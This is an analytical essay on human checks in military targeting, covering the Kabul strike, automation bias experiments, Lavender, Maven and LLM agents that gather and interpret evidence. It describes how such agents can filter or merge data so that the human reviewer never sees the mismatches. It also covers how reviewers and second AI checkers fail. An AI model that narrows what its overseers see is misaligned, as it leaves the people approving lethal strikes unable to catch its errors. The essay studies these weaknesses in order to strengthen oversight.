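On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and the strike team had intelligence that another attacker would use a white Corolla.

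The team followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and saw him stop at places it found suspicious. It also saw people load containers, which it took for explosives but which probably held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported in November 2021 that the strike had not broken the law. He blamed errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

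More time can make this kind of error worse. Suppose a team initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a driver is a bomber. It then sees five actions, such as loading a container, that are equally likely from a bomber and an aid worker. They should leave the estimate at 50 percent. If the team wrongly treats each action as twice as likely from a bomber, the odds double five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, and its estimate rises to 97 percent. Eight hours of watching can produce many such actions.

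Said's review found that the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the team fired. He told reporters that the child was easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for one. CNN reported that the CIA warned of possible civilians, including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

Said recommended placing someone with the strike team to challenge its conclusions, a role that armed forces call a red team. In Kabul, that person could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like on the same video, or watched the courtyard only for signs of civilians. Two minutes might have been enough to hold the launch if the challenger had seen the child and could speak directly to the commander.

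### Does an assigned challenger work?

Giving someone the job of objecting makes it socially easier to raise doubts. In Deir ez-Zor, an analyst had to interrupt colleagues who seemed sure of their identification. An assigned challenger who raised the same doubt would be doing their job, and the team should expect it.

An assigned objection may be easier to dismiss than a sincere one. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who really disagreed with their group prompted more original thinking than people told to play devil's advocate. A strike team may come to treat an assigned challenger's questions as a formality. If the challenger objects to every target, the commander cannot tell which objections matter. A challenger who has only the team's own video and labels may also make the same mistake as the team.

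The Pentagon took up the idea in its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the plan after the Kabul strike and press investigations into other civilian deaths. It called on commands to use red teams against confirmation bias throughout the targeting process, and for specialists to study how civilians live in an area and advise commanders. These specialists could give a challenger information that a strike team doesn't have, such as when a school is open. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would provide training and advice, and Congress established it in law.

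The Pentagon began cutting this work in early 2025. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the programme had about 200 people before the cuts, roughly 30 of them at the new centre. Former staff estimated that about 90 percent of the programme was gone. At Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, the team had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few positions for that war.

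Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has presented his wider changes as a way to make the armed forces more lethal and give commanders more freedom. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". When he dismissed senior military lawyers in February 2025, he said he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". A serious argument for this approach is that commanders, lawyers and target developers already have to protect civilians, and that a separate staff can add delay and reject valid targets without being responsible for losing a battle.

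No published figures show how many false targets the civilian-harm staff stopped or how many valid ones they delayed, so it is uncertain how the cuts affected targeting errors and delays. The effect on the time available for review is easier to estimate. Suppose a challenger needs ten minutes to examine a target. A list of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or about two eight-hour days for a team of ten and 21 for one person. Someone working alone would have to choose which targets to examine, and might skip a building that everyone considered a routine naval target.

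### What turns a doubt into a stop

For a doubt to prevent a strike, someone has to see evidence of the error, reach the person in charge, convince that person that the doubt is serious enough, and get the weapon held. If each of these four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 41 percent of justified doubts would stop a strike. Doubling the time available would do little for a step that fails for reasons other than lack of time.

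Anyone who doubts an identification needs access to the evidence behind it, and preferably to some evidence that the strike team has not used. A reviewer can question little in a summary that labels a vehicle as ISIS, but can check that label against the original video, the reason for the label and the no-strike list. In Kunduz, access to that list would have helped more than another hour of watching the hospital from the air.

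A direct line to the person who can stop the attack matters most once it has begun. MSF's warning took up to 19 minutes to get through, and Russia's took 27. The person who answers also needs either to know which aircraft is attacking which place or to be able to order every aircraft near the reported site to hold fire while someone finds out.

The commander and the person raising the doubt also need a known threshold for how much doubt is enough. Let p be the chance that the target is false, H the harm from striking a false target and C the cost of holding fire on a valid one. Holding fire is the better choice if pH > (1−p)C, which means that p has to be greater than

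C/(C+H)

If a missile launcher is about to fire on a town, holding fire might do as much harm as a mistaken strike. C and H are then equal, and the threshold for waiting is 50 percent doubt. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so waiting usually does less harm. If waiting a day does one ninety-ninth as much harm as hitting a school, 1 percent doubt is enough to justify waiting.

The values of H and C are moral and military judgements, which commanders can discuss more calmly before an operation than during one. In Kabul, the team thought a bomber might soon reach the airport, so holding fire seemed very dangerous. It would therefore have taken more doubt to stop the strike, and confirmation bias made the doubt seem smaller than it was.

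The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But neither rule specifies what percentage of doubt should stop a strike, and a team that has already labelled a camp as ISIS will think its information shows that the camp is not protected.

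Finally, someone must have the power to hold fire while others resolve the doubt. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan used that power. The analyst at Deir ez-Zor could only write down a concern and hope that someone with authority would read it. An army could let such an analyst pause a strike on a camp for ten minutes without giving them a permanent veto over the target. For a battery with an incoming missile one minute away, the same pause would amount to a decision not to fire.

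## What one reviewer of AI output catches

As software takes over more steps between sensor and weapon, the person who approves its finished recommendation has to do more of the checking. That person may be just as careful as the analysts and target developers in the older chain, but often has less time and sees less of the original data. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may therefore not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

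The reviewer also sees data that software has already made consistent. Suppose a drone's video shows three vehicles and a patrol reports four. An analyst who saw both would have a reason to look again. A program that combines them must choose one number before it can put a single symbol on a map. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, thinks a conventional system probably just displays the reading it rates most reliable, perhaps with a count of the other sensors that agreed. The reviewer can still find the mismatch by opening the video and the patrol report, if the system provides them and there is time.

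Baker calculates that a team of 20 making 1,000 decisions an hour has 72 seconds of one person's time for each. At about 42 decisions an hour, the rate of strikes on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, the same team would have almost half an hour for each.

At the faster rate, they could also divide the time unevenly. If they spent ten minutes on each of 50 targets, they would have 44 seconds for each of the other 950. This would work well if they knew which 50 were doubtful. But they would probably choose them by the software's own confidence ratings, so a false target that the software rated as certain would get 44 seconds.

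### Aircraft identification with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

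Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and that more knowledge corrects this.

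That conclusion needs some caution, because most participants were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so changing an answer did not necessarily show bias.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent of the answers right and the public group got 52 percent.

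The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). The totals include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after statistical adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

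Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, and take this to mean that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But they counted everyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice. Their totals roughly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent probably includes many people who had already answered correctly.

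Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when they described it as still in training (4.6 percent). The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who trusts a system because it passed its tests could be misled in the same way if the tests did not cover the local terrain or weather.

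The experiment is closer to a battery crew quickly identifying an aircraft than to a commander reviewing a building. Participants faced no danger, and the cadets volunteered for a small course bonus. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making explains the cadets' better results, but the study can't establish that. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

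Two features of the design probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a finished recommendation sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong in many rounds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may therefore barely check the next one.

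### A second person at the same screen

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes several older experiments on simulated flights in which the machine gave its instruction first. Skitka ran them with Kathleen Mosier. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge or the map showed something that required a response. In the first experiment, half of the 80 students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

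The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

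The second experiment tested whether another person would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Only one member of each pair pressed the buttons, but both were responsible for watching the display. The other member also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other work.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 percent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000, found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. Had partners erred independently, with either able to stop the other, pairs would have followed only 29 percent of the wrong instructions. A parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

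Telling students that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Students who were told about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

The task was simple and the participants were students, so the percentages don't transfer to a military headquarters. Checking was easier for the students than for a targeting officer because they had a gauge that was always right, but harder because they had to keep steering while they checked. The finding about pairs applies most directly to two officers who look at the same recommendation on the same display. It is consistent with *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, in which teams without individual feedback did no better than one person.

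### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known wartime account of such a reviewer concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that searched data on people in Gaza for suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the testimony, the army had accepted the system's output after a sample check, knowing that about 10 percent of the people it marked were misidentified.

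A 20-second check of this kind can catch only one type of error. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 were women now using a militant's old phone. (The ten is an invented figure.) The reviewer would notice these ten and approve the other 90, such as men who share a militant's name. More time would help only if the reviewer also had evidence to tell such men from the militants.

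The army denied the account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt part of the testimony. In a footnote citing later Washington Post reporting, they write that the early accounts of people having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

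No public records show how long officers spent on each target or how many recommendations they rejected. The testimony is therefore evidence that some officers did very little checking, but it is not a measured catch rate for the whole army. If commanders did accept a 10 percent error rate as policy, automation bias would be only part of the explanation, because the reviewers would have been following a rule that allowed those errors.

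### Somalia before and after Maven

Civilian deaths from American strikes in Somalia rose after the Pentagon introduced Maven's computer-vision software there. It began using the software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis by Airwars and The Intercept that draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of that date:

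| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If the deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

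The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The rounded fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes before and 31 of 153 after. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in four.

Other changes could also explain the figures. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This lifted stricter Obama-era rules that required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

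Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number from the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The "before" period in the Airwars comparison therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules, so it does not show what strikes were like under the old rules alone.

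The Intercept acknowledges that it is almost impossible to establish AI's part in the deaths because information about which strikes used Maven is still classified. It also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. These data contain no such evidence, but looser rules could have hidden a reduction. A useful test would compare strikes planned with and without Maven under the same rules and against similar targets.

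With 2.4 times as many strikes, the risk per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent just to keep the number of harmful strikes the same. Software that makes each strike decision somewhat safer can still lead to more civilian deaths if it allows an army to strike much more often.

### The case for better detection

A kill chain whose reviewer catches fewer errors may still be more accurate if the software makes far fewer errors. Skitka's first experiment supports both this argument and the warning about automation bias. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

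Students using the aid got about 83 of the 88 events it handled correctly right, compared with 72 for students without it. Of the 12 events the aid got wrong, students using it got fewer than six right, while the others got almost all 12. Using the aid therefore gained students about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. If they had relied on it to the same extent however often it was wrong, it would have helped overall as long as it was wrong about fewer than 20 percent of events.

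The students' score also almost exactly matched that of the aid, which handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, so as a group they did no better than if they had always obeyed it. And the score weights all mistakes equally, though a commander might prefer missing several missile launchers to hitting one school.

People also reject machine output that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, whose crew came to believe an airliner was a fighter although the Aegis system had recorded it correctly.

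The software has to be accurate enough to make up for the errors that the people it replaced used to catch. Suppose the old chain received 50 false targets per 1,000 and had four checkers, each of whom caught 30 percent of the false targets that reached them. If they made mistakes independently, about 12 false targets got through. With one remaining reviewer who also catches 30 percent, the software could send no more than 17 false targets per 1,000 to match that result. If automation bias reduced the reviewer's catch rate to 10 percent, the limit would be 13.

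But if the four old checkers read the same record and always missed the same errors, 35 false targets got through. The single reviewer with a 30 percent catch rate could then match them even if the software sent 50, so the army would lose nothing by removing the other three. The case for replacing them is therefore much stronger where they all used the same data than where each knew something different. (All these inputs are invented, since no army has published real ones.)

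The public accuracy figures for Maven describe software from at least two years ago. According to Manson's book, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Because of their age, these figures can't show whether people still outperform Maven.

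The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer comparison. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about civilian harm, a spokesperson said Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply included no error rate.

Even a current recognition rate for tanks would not show how often the software labels something else as a tank. Suppose there are 100 tanks among 10,000 vehicles. A program that recognises 84 of the tanks but mislabels 1 percent of the other vehicles produces 99 false targets, more than half of its list. One that recognises only 60 tanks but mislabels 0.1 percent of the other vehicles produces about ten, or 14 percent of its list. The second program would give the reviewer far fewer false targets but miss 24 more tanks. Neither the recognition rate nor the mislabelling rate would account for an outdated database record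 like the one behind the Minab strike.

A correct detection can also lead to a disputed strike. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the October 2019 American raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, later told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

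The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but this provided no evidence about whether its occupants were a threat, which was a separate judgement.

### Agents that choose the evidence

AI agents could also take over part of that judgement. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes agents built around a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The model turns a commander's instruction into a plan, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and repeats these steps until it meets the goal.

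In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent searches all the available sensor data and finds that three cameras have picked up a small amount of blue that matches the hostage's clothing. It reports the most likely truck and explains why.

The cameras show only that there is something blue on the truck. The agent interpreted that as a sign of the hostage, but the reviewer could easily treat it as three sources agreeing. If the agent searched 40 trucks and 5 percent of ordinary trucks carry something blue, about two would match by chance. A reviewer who sees only the best match, without the number of trucks searched or the other matches, can confirm that the colour is blue and still approve the wrong truck.

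An error can also enter when the agent describes the situation to its own components. Davidovic imagines an agent telling them that it is tracking trucks in a remote area. If radar then measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures one at 38, a component might reasonably match both readings to the same truck, since delay and viewing angle could explain the difference. If there were really two vehicles, the component would have removed the second, which might be a family's car, before the reviewer saw the output.

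Such an agent can also decide when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person for help. It might ask about the cases it finds doubtful and get good answers. But if it is confident in a wrong conclusion, a person would see that conclusion only at the final approval, after the agent had gathered and interpreted the evidence.

Davidovic concludes that some of these agents, especially those that combine data or manage a battle, are incompatible with effective human judgement over lethal force. It is unclear how many such systems armed forces already use, and Davidovic found no public evidence that the agents are at the centre of Lattice, the battle-management software made by the defence company Anduril. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced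 a $100 million prize for technology that lets people direct many autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Human analysts also choose what to collect and leave out evidence that doesn't fit, as the Uruzgan and Deir ez-Zor cases showed. An agent could do better in some respects, such as by keeping a complete record of its searches and the readings it discarded, which people rarely do. Davidovic also expects that an agent could recognise that a disagreement between a drone's vehicle count and a patrol's report is important in itself, whereas an older program might discard one of them.

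Such a record would make it possible to check the agent's choices, but someone would still have to read it. If an agent ran 200 searches for one target and a reviewer needed five seconds to judge each, the review would take almost 17 minutes. A reviewer with 72 seconds would get through 14 of the searches.

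## Which checks to rebuild, and how

A reviewer with 72 seconds for each target can't redo the work of an analyst, a target developer, a fire support officer and a lawyer. An army that removes those people can put some of their checks into software, but it has to give the rest to someone with different information and enough time to use it.

| Lost check | Error it caught | Can software replace it? | Independence it needs | How the replacement fails |
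|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription and arithmetic | Swapped digits or a wrong elevation, as in the 1944 artillery study | Yes, and usually better than people | A separately written program to test against | One fault affects every mission |
| Missing or default inputs | A blank altitude, one possible cause at Fort Drum | Yes | A value from another source, such as a terrain map | Operators type any number to get past the form |
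| Distance to friendly forces and protected places | A bomb requested on the sender's own position, as near Kandahar, or aimed at a listed hospital, as in Kunduz | Yes, for places on the list | Positions that don't come from the strike request | The list lacks the place or is out of date |
| Age of the record | A building that has changed use, as in Minab | Partly: it can block the strike, but someone must look at new evidence | Evidence newer than the record | Staff renew the date without looking |
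| Identity from a second source | A friendly or civilian aircraft taken for a missile, as with the Tornado and flight 752 | Partly, by comparing sources automatically | A different sensor or a flight schedule | Both sources use the same data, or the answer comes too late |
| Plausibility in context | Ordinary behaviour taken as hostile, as in Kabul | Only in part | Someone who has not yet accepted the identification | The reviewer sees only evidence that supports it |
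| Power to stop | An attack that someone already knows is wrong, as in Kunduz | No, though it can carry the message and hold the weapon | A line that bypasses whoever identified the target | Nobody answers, or the answer is too late |

Software should do the comparisons in the top three rows even where an army keeps its people, because it does them almost instantly and doesn't get tired. Judging plausibility is much harder to automate. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (an edition replaced in May 2026) says that people usually can't observe a target's function directly and may have to speculate to reach a plausible conclusion. A camera can show a building's walls and vehicles, but someone has to infer that the building is a barracks.

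A general rule about keeping a human in the loop wouldn't specify which of these errors that person should catch. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that rules should name the system and its use, because software for processing intelligence and software for nominating targets raise different problems.

### Blank fields and expired records

A program can refuse to compute firing data until every necessary field has a value. To do this, it must distinguish an altitude of zero from one that nobody entered. A hurried operator may still type any number, so the program should also look up the ground height at the target's map position and hold the mission if the entered altitude differs too much from it. The display could also label each value as typed, measured or default, so a supervisor can see which ones nobody has confirmed.

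Target records need an expiry date, after which the target comes off the strike schedule until somebody checks it. A warning is a weaker safeguard because the strike stays on the schedule unless somebody acts. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. An expired record would have forced them either to have someone check the school or to approve an exception.

A record's date must come from the newest evidence of military use, not from the latest review. How long the record should stay valid depends on how often buildings change use and how much doubt a commander will accept. If 2 percent of buildings change use each year (an invented rate), the chance that a record is wrong reaches 1 percent after six months and 10 percent after about five years. A commander who would hold fire at 1 percent doubt should let records expire after six months. Runways rarely change use,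 so their records could last longer than those of offices and warehouses in a town.

Suppose a command has 10,000 records and needs an hour to check each against a recent photograph and a public map. Checking every record every six months would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 11 full-time staff, while checking every five years would take 2,000 hours a year, or just over one. Some records would take much longer, as the update of North Korean targets did, but for most, someone would only need to confirm that nothing had changed.

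The design's main weakness is that staff who find no change in hundreds of records may start renewing dates without looking. The program could require them to attach an image taken after the old date and write down what in it indicates military use. Commanders will also need a way to override the block when an enemy unit is about to attack. They should have to do this one target at a time, because a button that renewed a whole list would make the block as easy to dismiss as a warning.

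### A second identification from different data

Several pieces of evidence can look independent when they have the same cause. Jesse Crifasi's article for the Modern War Institute describes a study that rejected the statistical method naive Bayes for targeting because it treats an object's speed, altitude and heading as independent evidence. Suppose each reading is five times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. Naive Bayes multiplies the three ratios and gets odds of 125 to 1 in favour of a missile. But a friendly aircraft may match a missile on all three readings simply because it is descending to land at the base that a battery protects. The combined evidence could then support odds of little more than 5 to 1.

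Targeting software should therefore show where each piece of evidence came from and count all evidence derived from the same source as one piece. In Belgrade, this would have reduced several apparent confirmations to one estimate from street numbers. The second identification should come from a source that would probably look different if the target had been misidentified, such as a flight schedule for an aircraft, or an online map or a school's website for a building.

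A missile battery can't wait a day for such evidence as a planner can, so the software has to send the flight schedule or the other radar's track automatically. If the link fails, the screen should show that no second source is available. Otherwise the crew may take the lack of an objection as agreement.

### Doubts and overrides

An analyst who doubts a target needs a way to attach that doubt to the target's official number so that everyone who opens the record sees it, which did not happen with the 2019 note about Minab. The software should then put the target on hold until a named person answers the doubt in writing.

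If analysts questioned 3 percent of 1,000 targets and each answer took half an hour, the answers would take 15 hours of work, which is manageable in a planned air campaign. An urgent warning during an attack needs a voice line to someone who can order the crew to stop, and assigned challengers could use the same line. The army also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers.

Every override of a block or a doubt should leave a record of who made it, why, and what information was on the screen. The record becomes useful when someone compares it with what the strikes hit. Suppose a headquarters overrides the block on 200 targets and 6 turn out to be false, while 2,000 ordinary targets include 10 false ones. The overridden targets were false six times as often, which is a good reason to override less. If the two rates were the same, the block would probably be stopping the wrong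 targets. If the only reason recorded for all 200 overrides was "operational necessity", people could still calculate the rates, but the log wouldn't help them understand the mistakes.

A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June would require some of these records, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The systems the bill covers would have to record target selection data and logic. The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses would be especially valuable because they usually go unrecorded.

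### Measuring a role before removing it

A log of a human relay's work should record what information exposed each error and whether anyone else in the chain had that information. Suppose an officer who listens to calls for fire catches 40 errors in three months. Thirty were misheard numbers, which a direct link would have prevented. An automatic comparison with friendly positions would have caught another six. The officer caught the last four because he heard patrols report moves that nobody had entered in the computer. The army could handle the first 36 without the officer, but for the other four it would still need someone to listen to the patrols or a reliable way to get their positions into the system.

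The army can then run the new chain alongside the old one for a while, without letting the new one fire. Suppose the old chain stops 30 false targets and the new one stops 40 from the same list, with 20 in common. The ten that only the old chain stopped deserve the most attention, even though the new chain stopped more overall, because they may reveal what the people in the old chain knew.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many false targets both chains missed. The old chain stopped 20 of the 40 that the new chain found. If those 40 are typical, the old chain stops about half of all false targets, and since it stopped 30, there were about 60 in total. The two chains together stopped 50, so about ten got past both. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is probably too low, because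 both chains are likely to find the same obvious errors.

Planting false targets measures more reliably how often a chain misses errors. To be 95 percent confident that a chain misses fewer than 1 percent of false targets of a given type, testers would have to plant about 300 of that type and see the chain stop every one. The test targets should look real to the reviewers, but the software that releases weapons must recognise them and refuse to fire. NORAD's false alarm in 1979 came from a realistic test that got into a live system.

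The US Air Force already has people who could help create the test targets. Its instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (8 June 2026) recommends that targeting analysts in flying squadrons develop scenarios and synthetic data for training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose teams at the major commands to help develop and evaluate decision-support software, and those teams could run the comparison. Money may be harder to find. The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous systems work under realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

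### How many reviewers it takes

Reviewing 1,000 targets an hour for ten minutes each takes 10,000 minutes of work every hour. That would require about 167 reviewers working at once, or about 500 over three shifts, which would remove most of the labour saving an army wanted from the software.

Actual operations have needed far fewer reviewers. On the first day of the war with Iran, about seven reviewers at a time could have spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1,000 targets, even if nobody had looked at any of them before the war. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the Pentagon added large language models. Reviewing all 5,000 would take about 35 people at a time. At these rates, a command that does not review every target has chosen to use its staff for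 other work.

At 1,000 an hour, an army might review only the riskiest 5 percent. That is 50 targets and 500 minutes of work, so nine reviewers at a time would be enough. Safety then depends mostly on the rule that selects those 50. Suppose the 1,000 targets include 20 false ones, and a reviewer stops 80 percent of the false targets they examine (both figures are invented):

| How the army selects targets for review | False targets reviewed | False targets stopped | False targets that get through |
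|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 1 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| 50 by a rule that finds half of the false ones | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 50 by a rule that finds 90 percent of them | 18 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The rule that finds half of the false targets would miss the other ten, and even perfect reviewers couldn't catch those because they would never see them. An army in that position would gain more from a better rule than from better reviewers. The rule could select targets that have old evidence, only one source, or a public building nearby on an independent map, but it should not rely on the targeting software's own confidence ratings. If a third of the records are old, they won't all fit into the 5 percent selected for review, and the army will need more reviewers or newer evidence.

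Someone also has to check the targets that the rule leaves out. A tenth reviewing post, staffed around the clock, could examine 144 of them a day, chosen at random. This post should find about one false target a day if the rule finds half of them, and about one every four days with the better rule. After a few weeks, the army would know roughly which of the two rules it had.

### A second AI model as the check

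A second AI model could review every target without adding staff. It would help most if it made different mistakes from the first, but recent research on large language models suggests that it often won't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models did this more often when they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both accurate. Choosing the two best models may therefore mean choosing two that make the same mistakes. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although good models may agree on a wrong answer because it is nearly right.

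*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result.

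When two checkers have the same miss rate, this correlation serves as the weight w in the formula for human dependence, w + (1−w)k. Suppose each misses 10 percent of false targets. With a correlation of 0.77, the second misses 79 percent of those the first missed, so 7.9 percent of all false targets get past both. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of the human forecasters, 2.8 percent would get past both, and if the checkers were completely independent, 1 percent would.

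The comparison probably makes AI checkers look worse than they are. Forecasters can all be wrong together because something unlikely happened, even if each of them reasoned well. Checkers deciding whether a building is a school can't share errors for that reason, because the answer is already settled. The human range also comes from a different study that used different questions.

A benchmark on Colombian law avoids the problem of uncertain events because its questions have known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Correlated errors may not explain the whole gap, since weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

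The same results suggest a better way to use a second model, which is to send disagreements between models to a person. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The vote was wrong on 15.7 percent, and in about nine out of ten of those cases some model had the right answer but was outvoted. An army that sent disagreements to a person would give that person a chance to catch such errors. The person could also have many false alarms to review, because at least one of 15 models will probably disagree on many questions that the vote gets right. Using two models would produce fewer false alarms but also fewer useful disagreements.

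None of the three studies tested models on military images, and newer models may do better. But two models that read the same outdated record will usually make the same mistake, however capable they are. A second model is more likely to help if it gets different evidence and a different task, and doesn't see the first model's conclusion. For example, it could search public maps for signs that a building is a school. The army should then plant errors and count how many both models miss, as it would for two people.

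### Safeguards in design or in real time

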